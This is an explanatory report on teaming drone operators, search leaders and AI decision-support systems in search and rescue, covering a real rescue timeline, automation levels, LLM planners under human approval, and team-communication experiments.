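# Teaming a drone operator, human team members and an AI decision-support system in the field

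## The people, the drone and the AI that advises them

Rescue services, fire brigades and armed forces fly small drones to look at ground that people would cross slowly or at some risk. In Scientific American's *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue*, a rescuer in Chaffee County, Colorado, said a drone can cover almost a square mile an hour in good visibility. The *drone operator* controls or supervises the aircraft, and an *image analyst* works the camera or studies its pictures (military crews call this person the payload or sensor operator). A *team leader*, such as a search leader or commander, decides how to respond to what the drone finds, and the *ground team* goes to the place and acts.

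Some of these teams now also use an *AI decision-support system*, which is software that detects, predicts, summarises or recommends while a person makes the decisions. Researchers use the term *human-autonomy team* for a group in which at least one person and one machine agent depend on each other for a shared task. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) assigns the overall mission and the high-level decisions to people, while the machine carries out the tasks they give it. Most practitioners would divide the work in roughly the same way.

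### One search, from launch to rescue

*First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System* (Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually exact timeline of a real mission. On 28 June 2021, a 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease, who had suffered a stroke the day before, left his house in the village of Cergowa in south-east Poland and did not return. His family raised the alarm at 23:30. By 00:10, foot patrols, quad bike patrols and a rescue dog were out. The police led the search, and mountain rescuers and volunteer firefighters did much of the work.

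The drone first flew at about 03:00, carrying a thermal camera along the meadow roads. An analyst watched the video and saw nobody. At 06:00 the police halted the search to reorganise and draw new sectors, and they resumed at noon.

In the afternoon, the drone instead flew over one sector at a time with its camera pointing straight down, taking overlapping photographs so that each patch of ground appeared in several. The crew copied the photographs to a laptop running SARUAV, a Polish program for finding people in aerial images. SARUAV cuts each photograph into squares of 640 by 640 pixels and passes them through a neural network that its makers trained on aerial pictures of people. It puts a yellow pin on a map wherever it finds something that resembles a person. The analyst opens each pin, looks at the enlarged patch of the photograph, and confirms or rejects the detection.

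The flight that photographed the missing man took off at 13:26 and lasted 13 minutes. He appeared in three of its 121 photographs. The software processed the set in 1 minute 50 seconds and returned 32 hits, which included him in all three photographs. But the analyst stopped partway through checking the hits from that flight. At 16:20, heat, thunderstorms and exhaustion stopped the ground search. The analyst returned to the hits only after 18:00, confirmed the man at 18:21 and passed on his coordinates. Rescuers set out at 18:25 and found him alive five minutes later.

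Copying, processing and checking that flight's images took 5 minutes 48 seconds of work, but the find came about four and three-quarter hours after the flight ended. Niedzielski and colleagues call the delay unnecessary and recommend starting analysis as soon as the drone lands. Their account is not quite consistent, because elsewhere they describe the analysts as working through the afternoon break. The man could have died because of the delay. He had been outdoors for more than 24 hours, and the paper cites an older study from Virginia in which 46% of Alzheimer's patients who had been outdoors that long were dead when searchers reached them.

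Each member of this team had different information. The operator could see the aircraft and its camera picture. The analyst had the pins and the enlarged photographs, but only for ground the operator had flown over. The police commander had a map of sectors and whatever the others reported. The ground teams faced high grass, dense bushes and deep valleys, where searchers walking two metres apart could have missed a man lying down. For most of the afternoon, nobody in the field knew that the laptop held a photograph showing the missing man.

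A live video link shortens such gaps but does not eliminate them. In *The Efficiency of Drones Usage for Safety and Rescue Operations*, a Polish study of how to organise drone sections, the first image reaches the operator's workstation in the sixth minute of an operation and other participants' mobile devices in the eighth.

### Detectors, planners and language-model assistants

SARUAV places its pins using a *detector*, software that marks objects in images. Some detectors, including SARUAV's, look for human shapes. Others look for patches of unusual colour, which can work when only a jacket or a helmet shows. In ten test flights, SARUAV found 67 of 70 people. A person counted as found if the software marked them in at least one of several photographs, so this figure is a poor guide to the chance of detecting someone in any single photograph. The published results also don't include a count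 of false alarms. Several of the paper's authors work for the company that sells the program.

Detectors have since found people elsewhere. In July 2025, Italian mountain rescuers were looking for Nicola Ivaldo, a climber missing since the previous September on Monviso, a 3,841-metre peak. According to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, their drones took 2,600 images of the north face in five hours, and in one afternoon the software picked out a cluster of red pixels that proved to be the dead climber's helmet. According to NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet*, the software listed "suspicious spots", and the drone pilots flew back once rain and fog allowed to see what the red pixels were. Armed forces use detectors as well. In the United States, Project Maven detects and tags objects in imagery so that analysts can choose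 where to look first, according to the Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023).

A *planner* proposes routes, search areas or tasks. SARUAV also has planning functions. Before any flight, it uses several mathematical models to estimate where the missing person is likely to be, as its developer Tomasz Niedzielski explained in Science in Poland's *The system SARUAV developed by Wrocław scientists will significantly shorten the search*. Rescuers have long made such estimates by rule. At Cergowa they used the "bike wheel model", in which they draw a small and a large circle on the map and focus on the roads, paths and streams within them. Two of the drone flights in that search overlapped, and others left a considerable gap between the areas they covered, which better planning could have prevented. Niedzielski and colleagues recommend that a planner (in their case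 a person at a computer) draw the sectors and that the crew load them into the drone.

The third kind of support is a *language-model assistant*, which answers questions in ordinary language and summarises reports. A search leader might ask it which sectors nobody has covered since noon, or have it condense two hours of radio messages into a paragraph. There is little evidence from the field. In 2023 the Atlantic Council described Ukrainian forces using language-processing tools to translate and analyse intercepted Russian communications, and a US Marine Corps school trying out large language models in planning war games. Neither example involved a drone team on a mission. The Council also warned that the models of the time made things up, though models have improved a great deal since then.

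Rescue teams' use of detectors in the field is well documented up to July 2025, and they very likely still use them in 2026. A few European rescue units already had software with planning functions in 2021, so use of those functions in 2026 is likely but unconfirmed. Field use of language-model assistants in drone teams is unconfirmed and should not be assumed.

### Situation awareness, workload, level of automation and trust

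*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. At 16:20 the people running the Cergowa search knew that the patrols were tired and that storms were coming, but not that the drone had already photographed the man. The photograph did not improve the team's situation awareness until a person had looked at the right pin and told the others.

*Workload* is the demand a task makes on a person's attention and time, relative to how much of each they have. Croatian mountain rescuers study drone photographs by eye. Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues describe this work as long, tiresome and prone to error in *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS*. The four flights that SARUAV processed at Cergowa yielded 782 photographs. Assuming half a minute per photograph, an analyst would have needed six and a half hours to go through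 them. The software reduced them to 81 hits, which took a little over six minutes to check. The lower workload did not by itself produce a quick find, because someone still had to make time to check the hits.

*Level of automation* describes how much of a task the machine does before a person must act or approve. It is useful to assess this separately for each stage of the task. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) lists the stages that researchers commonly use: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. SARUAV automates much of the second stage but not the third or fourth. An analyst must confirm each hit, a person must decide to send rescuers, and the rescuers go on foot. A system that used the same detector but automatically dispatched a ground team on every hit would have a far higher level of automation.

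*Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, gives the standard definition of *trust*: the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An analyst who opens only the pins and then moves on to the next flight trusts the detector. The analyst hasn't looked at the photographs in which the detector marked nothing, and so is uncertain, since the man may be in one of them, and vulnerable, since the search fails if he is.

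Trust in this sense is an attitude, so it differs from *reliance*, which is what the person does. An analyst may distrust a detector and still rely on it when there is no time to look at everything. Research on human teams often defines trust slightly differently, as the willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects a good outcome. Lyons and colleagues also cite this definition. It is closer to behaviour, so studies using the two definitions may not measure quite the same thing.

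### Automation, autonomy and the machine's place in the team

*Automation* does a narrow, well-defined job in a way its designers set in advance. *Autonomy*, as Lyons and colleagues use the word, also implies that a system can make decisions independently of human control, handle situations it wasn't designed for, and to some extent direct its own actions. In their example, a pilot sets an autopilot as casually as someone picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would recoil if an autonomous drone replaced a trusted human wingman on a dangerous mission, even though the pilot's life depends on the machine in both cases.

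The boundary between automation and autonomy is less firm than these definitions suggest. Lyons and colleagues concede that all such machines are deterministic and algorithmic, so the distinction depends partly on how the person working with them sees them. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, treat autonomy as a higher level of automation. Hagos and colleagues emphasize learning, and contrast autonomous systems with traditional automation, which follows rules written in advance.

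Whether SARUAV counts as automation or as an autonomous system depends on the test. Its neural network learned from examples, so a test based on learning places it closer to autonomy. But the detector cannot choose a sector, request another flight or redirect the search, so it is automation when judged by the decisions it can make. The second test is more useful to a team in the field, because people can see from it which decisions remain theirs.

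A machine can also take different places in a team. Lyons and colleagues report a scheme with three roles:

- It can help one person with that person's own task. The detector at Cergowa did this for the analyst, and most research on decision support has studied this role.
- It can act as a member of the team in its own right. A drone that chose its own search pattern and reported finds directly to the ground team would come close.
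- It can support the team as a whole, for instance by keeping a summary of all reports that everyone can read.

The same software can move between these roles when the team changes who receives its output. If SARUAV's pins had appeared on the police commander's screen as well as the analyst's, the program would have begun to serve the whole team. Whether any of this makes an AI a "teammate" is a separate dispute that affects how to divide tasks and authority.

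### The worked search

The following search is invented, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. It serves as the running example from here on.

A walker has gone missing in open hill country. The search team has one drone, a drone operator, an image analyst, a search leader and a ground team of two. An AI detector helps the analyst but has no authority to send anyone out. The analyst reports possible finds to the search leader, who decides whether the ground team goes.

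| Fixed quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Images from the drone | 2,000 |
| Images that show the walker | 4 |
| Images that do not show the walker | 1,996 |
| Share of images showing a person that the detector flags | 90% |
| Share of images showing no person that the detector flags | 2% |

Nobody in the team knows the second and third rows during the search. The four images are overlapping photographs of the same spot, like the three that showed the man at Cergowa. Both percentages apply to single images, so the 90% is not comparable with SARUAV's 67 people out of 70. The chance that any one flag is false depends on how many of the 2,000 images are empty as well as on the 2% rate, and the analyst has to allow for this when checking. The invented detector keeps the same rates throughout, whereas real detectors do better over some ground than over other ground. In the SARUAV tests, the share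 of people found ranged from 86% to 100% between flights.

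## Dividing tasks and authority

The worked search does not specify who picks the next area to photograph, who can call the drone back, or whether anyone looks at the images the detector leaves unflagged. Gaps like these can harm a search. At Cergowa, a rule about who must be told might have shortened the delay before the analyst opened the remaining hits.

### A procedure for a small team

The usual starting point is a model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It sets a level of automation separately for each of the four stages described earlier. A team can turn this into a procedure:

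1. List the tasks in the mission.
2. Split each task into gathering, analysing, deciding and acting.
3. Set a level of automation for each part.
4. For each part, name who proposes, who checks, who decides, who can veto and who must be told.

The model covers the first three steps. The fourth is for teams, where "a person decides" is too vague to be useful.

For the third step, many studies use a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, reprinted in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022). At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the machine suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the machine acts. At level 7 the machine acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 10 it acts without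 regard to the person. The paper also repeats a rule of thumb from earlier research that high levels are acceptable for gathering and analysing information, but decisions and actions need lower levels when a mistake could do serious harm.

For the worked search, the result could look like this.

| Part of the work | Stage and level | Proposes | Checks | Decides | Can veto | Must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
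| Choose the next area to photograph | Deciding, 1 | Image analyst | Drone operator | Search leader | Drone operator, if the flight is unsafe | Ground team |
| Fly the area and take the images | Gathering, 5 | Flight software | Drone operator | Drone operator | Search leader | Image analyst |
| Flag images that may show the walker | Analysing, 7 | Detector | Image analyst | Detector, within its settings | Image analyst | Image analyst |
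| Look through unflagged images | Analysing, 1 | Image analyst | Drone operator, for time left in the air | Search leader | Nobody | Drone operator |
| Report a possible find | Deciding, 4 | Detector | Image analyst | Image analyst | Nobody | Search leader |
| Send the ground team | Deciding, 1 | Image analyst | Search leader, against the map | Search leader | Ground team, if the route is unsafe | Drone operator |
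| Walk to the place and look | Acting, 1 | Search leader | Ground team | Ground team | Search leader | Whole team |

The row on unflagged images is easy to forget. When the detector flags an image, it works at level 7, because the analyst sees the flag. When it does not flag an image, it works at something like level 8, because the analyst learns what is in the image only by opening it. Unless someone is assigned to decide whether to open unflagged images, the detector's misses will go uncorrected.

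The row on reporting a find has a different weakness, because the analyst both checks the flag and decides what to do with it. If the analyst wrongly rejects a true flag, nobody else will know. If the team has someone to spare, that person could review the rejected flags. Otherwise, the analyst could at least tell the search leader how many flags remain unopened.

Changing one cell can change a person's job. If the software sent its flags straight to the ground team's phones, the search leader would move from "decides" to "must be told" without anyone intending to demote them.

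The levels may not be reliable predictors. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, accept that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can fail to match real operations. So the levels in the table are best treated as a first draft, which the team should expect to revise after a few exercises.

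### How many people the work needs

Teams that are short of people will ask whether the drone operator can also study the images. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) tested something close to this with soldiers who had years of experience with remote-controlled robots. In a simulated control room, the soldiers guided a slow ground vehicle along a border fence, with one camera for driving and another for watching the fence. Pairs who split the driving and watching took 3 seconds to identify a hazard on the fence and missed 2% of hazards, while a soldier doing both jobs took 9 seconds and missed 5%. However, the watcher in a pair had to tell the driver to stop, and the vehicle often stopped late.

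Only six soldiers worked in pairs and three worked alone, so the exact figures don't mean much. A ground vehicle also needs more steering than a drone that holds its own position, so combining the jobs may hurt performance less with a drone. Still, the result supports keeping the operator and the analyst separate when there are enough people.

The same group also compared crews flying several simulated drones. Experienced military drone operators watched a building, reported vehicles that entered or left, and followed suspicious ones. Some worked in teams with one drone each, and others worked alone. In most of the solo runs, the operator had a software toolkit that could repeat a camera path, jump through a list of points, make one drone follow another, or steer the aircraft by its camera. The toolkit did much less than a modern AI decision-support system, since it did not recognise vehicles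 or recommend decisions.

| Crew | Missed exits | Missed entrances | Duplicate reports | Time to stabilise the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators, two drones | 2% | 3% | 15% | 10 min |
| One operator, two drones | 2% | 4% | 5% | 6 min |
| One operator with toolkit, two drones | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2 min |
| Three operators, three drones | 1% | 1% | 25% | 13 min |
| One operator with toolkit, three drones | 3% | 3% | 8% | 3.5 min |

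Adding a second person barely helped when there were two drones. The teams said the mission was so calm it was boring, and they reported the same vehicle twice far more often than a lone operator did. Extra people did help when there were three drones. The three-person teams missed 1% of vehicle exits, compared with 3% for the lone operator, and Porat and colleagues report that the teams performed significantly better overall. But a quarter of the teams' reports were duplicates, and the teams needed 13 minutes to settle into the mission, which is a long time if a drone's battery lasts half an hour.

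Only the lone operator had the toolkit, so we can't tell from this comparison how three people with the same tools would have done. It also involved only eight operators. I trust the findings about duplicate reports and the slow start more than the difference in misses, because both findings appeared with two drones as well as three.

Both arrangements broke down at four drones. Lone operators felt lost in front of four video feeds, and some ignored one. Teams of four talked constantly and sent many duplicate reports. Porat and colleagues concluded that a team needs either agreed rules for working together or tools that do part of the coordinating. One tool they later found useful shows each operator which drone has the best view of that operator's target.

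The number of drones one person can handle depends heavily on the task. In an earlier experiment by the same group, operators could supervise about 15 drones when they only had to watch for faults in systems such as engines and communications. When the job included cameras and a mission, and the operators had no toolkit, seven out of ten gave up on handling three drones before the scenarios ended. A search for a missing person is mostly camera work, so the three-drone result is the relevant one. A modern detector that monitors the feeds might let one operator handle more drones, but that would need to be tested separately.

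### Advice, consent or veto

Rebensky and colleagues kept the crew at one person and varied how much the software did. Their 41 participants each supervised four simulated drones flying over desert towns, in four five-minute missions. They had to identify soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose a route free of enemies for a convoy. Most participants (83%) had less than five hours of experience with drones.

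Each participant worked at all four levels of automation, in varying order:

- In *manual*, the software photographed possible targets and the person classified them.
- In *advice*, it also suggested a classification, which the person then entered by hand.
- In *consent*, it filled in the classification and the person confirmed or changed it.
- In *veto*, it classified and confirmed every target itself, and the person could review and correct the results.

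The last label is a little misleading. This was level 7 on the ten-level scale, where the machine acts first, so the person could only correct its decisions afterward.

The simulated detector was deliberately imperfect, and the participants knew this. It missed two of the 26 targets in each mission. It also mislabelled two of the 24 it found, except in manual mode, where it did not classify targets.

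| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Wrong convoy route chosen (of 41) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto gave significantly better identification, lower workload and less stress than manual and advice, but did not differ significantly from each other on any of the three. With advice, the person still had to inspect each picture and enter an answer, and participants rated it less effective than having no suggestions. Nobody using advice picked the wrong route, but the counts are so small that this could be luck.

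If the software missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled two more, it would have identified 22 correctly on its own, or about 85%. People working manually did no better. With consent and veto, the person and the software together scored roughly four percentage points higher than the software would have alone. That gain is useful, but well short of what a supervisor who caught every mistake would have achieved.

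Participants left the largest share of mislabelled targets uncorrected in the veto condition. Rebensky and colleagues suggest complacency as the cause and favour consent for this kind of mission. They are less clear about whether participants caught more errors under consent or advice, because they report that uncorrected labels increased with each level but later describe consent as the best condition for catching them. The missions were also too short to show how well someone who has only been reviewing can take over when the automation fails.

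This supports the way the table handles a possible find in the worked search, with one change. The detector should send each flag as a report with the image and coordinates already filled in, so that the analyst only has to confirm or reject it. An analyst who has to retype everything saves little effort and still has to deal with the detector's errors.

### Language models that make the plan

Those simulated drones had a fixed list of things to look for. A language model can take on more of the deciding stage, because it can turn a loosely worded goal into a plan. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a planner, built for three simulated drones. One drone maps obstacles, one searches for survivors with an infrared camera and one relays the radio signal.

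The operator gives the goal by voice or by marking an image. The planner splits it into tasks and writes the flight code for them. Before takeoff, the operator sees a short summary and can open the model's reasoning and the code. If the operator rejects the plan, for example because of a weather alert in the northwest, the objection becomes a constraint and the planner produces a new plan.

Ten operators, from novices to experts, tried four methods in each of ten random disaster scenes.

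| | Manual | Language model alone | Planner without human feedback | Planner with human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search coverage | 94.8% | 71.3% | 92.3% | 96.2% |
| Survivors found | 93.1% | 68.5% | 79.8% | 94.8% |
| Missions completed without a violation | 87% | 11% | 62% | 94% |
| Average mission time | 1,295 s | 393 s | 387 s | 463 s |

Human feedback raised the share of completed missions from 62% to 94%, although it increased coverage by only about four points. Without feedback, drones flew into wind zones that appeared after the mission began, or the relay drone took a poor position and the team lost its link. The planner covered ground well but coped badly with events that were missing from its information. The human check added 76 seconds on average, a delay that seems well worth the increase in completed missions.

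The comparison with manual control is much weaker, because "manual" meant that people wrote and debugged Python code to fly the drones. Rescue crews don't work that way, so the time saved is little guide to how much time the system would save them. I would also set the workload scores aside, because the text and the results table are inconsistent on whether human feedback raised or lowered workload. The planner ran on Qwen-14B-Chat, a small language model from 2023, so the 11% for the model alone is no guide to how current models would do. Even a better model, though, would have no information about wind that nobody had reported to it.

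A person approved every plan in that system. With many drones and clues, this would soon overload the operator. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) instead sets out rules for when drones may act alone, when they must notify a person and when they must ask first.

The system assigns a probability to each of five search strategies, such as searching near the missing person's last known position or along trails or waterways. If one strategy is clearly the most likely, a drone may follow it or switch to it freely, but needs human approval to switch away from it. If several strategies are about equally likely, a drone may switch among them but must notify the operator.

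A clue changes the probabilities by a simple rule. The system multiplies the probability of the strategy that the clue supports by 1 + γ, where γ is the strength of the clue, and rescales all five so that they add up to 1. In one of the paper's examples, region search has a probability of 0.65 and waterways 0.12. In another, a red hat in a lake matches the missing girl's description and has a strength of 0.8. Putting the two together:

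- Waterways becomes 0.12 × 1.8 = 0.216, and the five probabilities now add up to 1.096.
- After rescaling, waterways has 0.216 / 1.096, or about 0.20.
- Region search has 0.65 / 1.096, or about 0.59.

Region search still dominates, so a drone would have to ask for permission before leaving it to search the lake. Similarly, in the paper's simulation, the red hat triggered an alert and a person confirmed the change of strategy. The drones then found the child on the lakeshore.

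The drones get more autonomy when the system's probabilities make it less clear which strategy is right. This makes sense if the probabilities are sound, because switching between two equally good options does little harm. But the researchers set many of those probabilities by their own judgement. If the probabilities are wrong, the drones can make a bad switch on their own, and the operator will find out only afterwards.

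A drone may make a minor detour on its own, such as two minutes to inspect a red object in a tree, but major ones go into a queue for a person or the central planner. Separate software agents look for legal, ethical and safety objections and pass unresolved disputes to the operator. A *safety envelope* sets hard limits, including battery reserves and no-fly areas, that the language model cannot override.

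Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested the design in simulation with GPT-4o, and it behaved as they expected, but they did not test it with rescue workers. Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds, so a chain of five would take at least two and a half minutes per clue.

In a follow-up, the same group (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025) argues in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* that a language model reviewing its own plan may repeat its mistake. They added a separate program that checks the AI's plans by mapping where the missing person could have walked in the time available and what terrain such a person tends to seek out. The program then approves the proposed search area, sends it to a human or rejects it.

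| Position of the clue | Approved | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the likely search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from the last known position | 26% | 30% | 44% |

These figures come from runs in which the checker did not use the clue. When it shifted its estimate of the person's position toward the clue, it approved more plans in both groups. That saves the operator work but makes the check less independent, because the checker uses a clue only after the language model has classified it as relevant. In a simpler test of that classification, the model was right in 57 of 60 cases, and all three errors were relevant clues that it classified as irrelevant. The study measured how often the checker intervened, not whether the approved plans would have found anyone sooner.

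Even for clues in sensible places, this version would have sent the operator 43% of its plans. A team adopting such a system should count how many requests it produces in an hour and make sure somebody has time to answer them.

### Teammate or tool

Some researchers would describe these planners as teammates. The dispute over that word is partly about how to design AI and partly about what people will expect from it.

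The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI, favours designing AI to work well as a teammate. Its committee argues that this makes AI more centred on people, because designers can draw on over three decades of research into how teams succeed. The committee still expects that people will need to manage AI carefully for the foreseeable future, according to a summary by the Naval Postgraduate School.

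*Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter test for counting a machine as a teammate. The machine must have its own role, direct some of its own behaviour and depend on others for a shared goal. The review found 76 experimental studies that fit these criteria. The detector in the worked search has a role but directs none of its own behaviour, so it probably fails the test.

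Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and the best-known critic of the teammate idea, thinks comparing computers to teammates misleads designers. People are responsible for what they do and computers aren't, so he would rather build powerful tools that people direct. He also objects to the ten-level scale because its single line from manual to automatic suggests that more automation always means less human control. Software can offer high levels of both. For example, a modern camera sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer chooses the picture.

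Experiments have not settled whether teams work better with AI members. In NeoCITIES, a simulation in which teams send resources to emergencies, researchers compared teams of three made up of people, AI agents or a mixture. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, teams that included AI had better situation awareness, and more AI agents improved it further. The all-human teams scored poorly on awareness but had the strongest *team cognition*, roughly the members' shared understanding of the task and of each other. In other experiments, all-human drone crews coordinated better than crews in which software replaced the pilot.

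Another experiment suggests that merely believing a teammate is an AI can harm a team's performance. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled the supposed AI. The mixed teams still did worse overall than the all-human ones, although the difference was not significant on easy tasks. These teams already had an expert in the AI's role, so a better detector or planner may not be enough to make a mixed team work well under pressure.

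Much of this research involves teams unlike those in the field. Of the 58 experimental set-ups counted in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), 34 paired one person with one AI. Set-ups with more people still had only one AI, and most of the tasks were games. In this report's example search, only one of the five people works directly with the detector.

*Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) collects essays on this ongoing debate. For a rescue team, I think research on teamwork helps in deciding how the AI should communicate, but the team should treat the AI as a tool when assigning authority, because somebody has to answer for the decision and the software can't.

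### Who answers for the outcome

In the United States, the Part 107 rules for small drones make the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and give them final authority over it. This is why the drone operator in the table can veto a flight that the search leader wants. A person also needs a waiver to pilot more than one drone at a time under Part 107, so a US team flying under these rules could not copy the lone operator with three drones without one. Some public agencies fly under separate authorisations with their own conditions.

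European rules can cause confusion because they call whoever runs the operation, often an organisation, the "UAS operator" and the person at the controls the "remote pilot". Both have duties under these rules. The drone operator in the worked search is the remote pilot.

The main US policy for weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and it doesn't cover unarmed drones. Military law and the law of war make commanders responsible for what their units do, even when they use an AI recommendation.

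Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, those used for certain sensitive purposes listed in the Act. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article makes the overseer personally liable for every error. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply as of October 2026.

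The detector in the worked search may fall outside the high-risk category, since it only marks photographs for an analyst. But the Act lists systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities as high-risk, so software that sent the ground team out on every flag would probably qualify, even if it used the same detector.

Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army unit lends its drone and software to a rescue team for a civilian search, the system is no longer used exclusively for those purposes, and the Act can apply to it.

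## Deciding who tells whom what, and when

A search leader with the authority to send out the ground team still has to wait for someone to report a find, and at Cergowa that report did not come until the evening.

Researchers distinguish between *pushing* information, which means giving it to a teammate before they ask, and *pulling* it, which means having to ask for it. A team has to decide which messages people and software should push, through which channel, and what to do when a message doesn't arrive.

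### Why a team can have the facts and still fail

Nancy Cooke, who studies teams at Arizona State University, explains a good team more by how its members interact than by what they know and how much of that knowledge they share. In her theory of *interactive team cognition*, the team's thinking consists of its members' communication and coordination. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) infer from this that a team whose members have all the right knowledge will still probably fail if they coordinate badly.

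Cooke's 2019 talk *Can Autonomy be a Good Team Player?* lists the theory's three assumptions: team cognition is an activity, not a property or product of the team; it depends on context; and it is best measured on the team as a whole rather than by testing each member separately.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated drone crews in Cooke's laboratory. New crews performed and interacted better over their first four missions, but their individual and collective knowledge did not improve. In another experiment, 39 crews of three returned after a break of a few weeks or a few months, some with the same members and some with a new mix. Only the unchanged crews with the short break performed as well as before. Yet the quality of interaction rose only in the mixed crews, and nobody's knowledge had changed.

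These results show that knowledge and interaction do not always go together. They are weaker evidence that knowledge matters less than interaction, because everyone had trained to a set standard before the first mission, and Cooke reports that most changes in knowledge happen early. One knowledge test asked people to rate how closely pairs of terms such as "altitude" and "focus" were related. This test could easily miss what a person has learned about working with a particular teammate.

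### Three messages for one photograph

The laboratory's simulated crew has a *navigator*, who plans the route, a *pilot*, who controls heading, altitude and airspeed, and a *photographer*, who works the camera. The pilot does the drone operator's job, and the photographer does part of the image analyst's. In a 40-minute mission they try to photograph 11 or 12 targets. Each target takes three steps:

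1. *Inform.* The navigator tells the pilot which target comes next, any limits on airspeed and altitude there, and the effective radius, which is how close the aircraft must be for the photograph to count.
2. *Negotiate.* The pilot and the photographer agree on an altitude and airspeed that suit the target and the camera settings.
3. *Give feedback.* The photographer tells the other two whether the photograph is good, so that the pilot knows whether to leave or go round again.

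The timing of a message matters as much as its content. Bibyk, Blaha and Myers (2021) explain in *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* that the photographer can't take a good picture while the aircraft is still changing speed or altitude. If the navigator sends the limits just as the aircraft reaches the target, the pilot gets the right information too late to use it well.

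Cooke's group turns the timing into a score, κ. It divides the time from information to feedback by the time from negotiation to feedback:

κ = (time of feedback − time of information) / (time of feedback − time of negotiation)

Suppose the navigator informs the pilot at 0 seconds, the pilot and photographer negotiate at 60 seconds, and the photographer gives feedback at 90 seconds. Then κ is 90 / 30, or 3. If the pilot and photographer had negotiated before the navigator informed the pilot, κ would be below 1. The score describes timing, and a higher value isn't necessarily better.

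### The synthetic-pilot experiment

Cooke and her colleagues used this task to test whether software could fill the pilot's seat as a full member of the crew. Thirty teams, ten of each kind, flew five 40-minute missions and communicated only by text. The navigator and photographer were always volunteers, but the pilot varied:

- In ten teams the pilot was a *cognitive model*, a program that imitates how people read, remember and act. It had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It was not a language model of the modern kind.
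- In ten teams the pilot was a novice, recruited like the other two.
- In ten teams the pilot was a trained experimenter, who followed a script for asking questions and passing on information at the right moment.

| Average | Cognitive model | Novice | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Target-processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
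| Process rating (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Teams began each mission with 1,000 points and lost some for alarms, warnings, missed targets and slow photography. Target-processing efficiency measured only how long a team spent inside a target's radius before it had a good photograph, and less time earned a higher score. For the process rating, two experimenters judged whether the right information reached the right person clearly and in time.

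The trained experimenter's teams did best on every measure. Team scores did not differ significantly between the cognitive model's teams and the novices' teams, so the researchers describe the two as equal. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) likewise conclude in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, the journal version of the experiment, that the software teams performed as well at the mission level but processed targets less efficiently.

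The two findings are compatible because the team score measures performance over a whole mission. A crew that takes too long over each target can still end with a similar total if it has time to spare and avoids other penalties. The efficiency score covers only the periods when the three members depend on each other, and in those periods the software teams were significantly slower than the novices. A search team should care more about this second kind of measure, such as the time from taking an image to telling the search leader about it.

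Even the equal team scores need some caution. With ten teams of each kind, and scores that varied by about 94 points within each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. In four of the software teams' 50 missions, the program stopped interacting, even when its teammates sent clear and timely messages. The researchers replaced those four scores with statistical estimates. That is reasonable for studying how a working program coordinates, but it overstates how well the program would perform in the field, where those missions would have failed.

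In 120 earlier test runs with simple software partners, the program averaged 889 as a pilot, well above the novices' 765. With human partners it averaged 608, although the technical failures account for part of the drop. A team offered an AI with impressive results from tests without people should ask how it performed with human partners.

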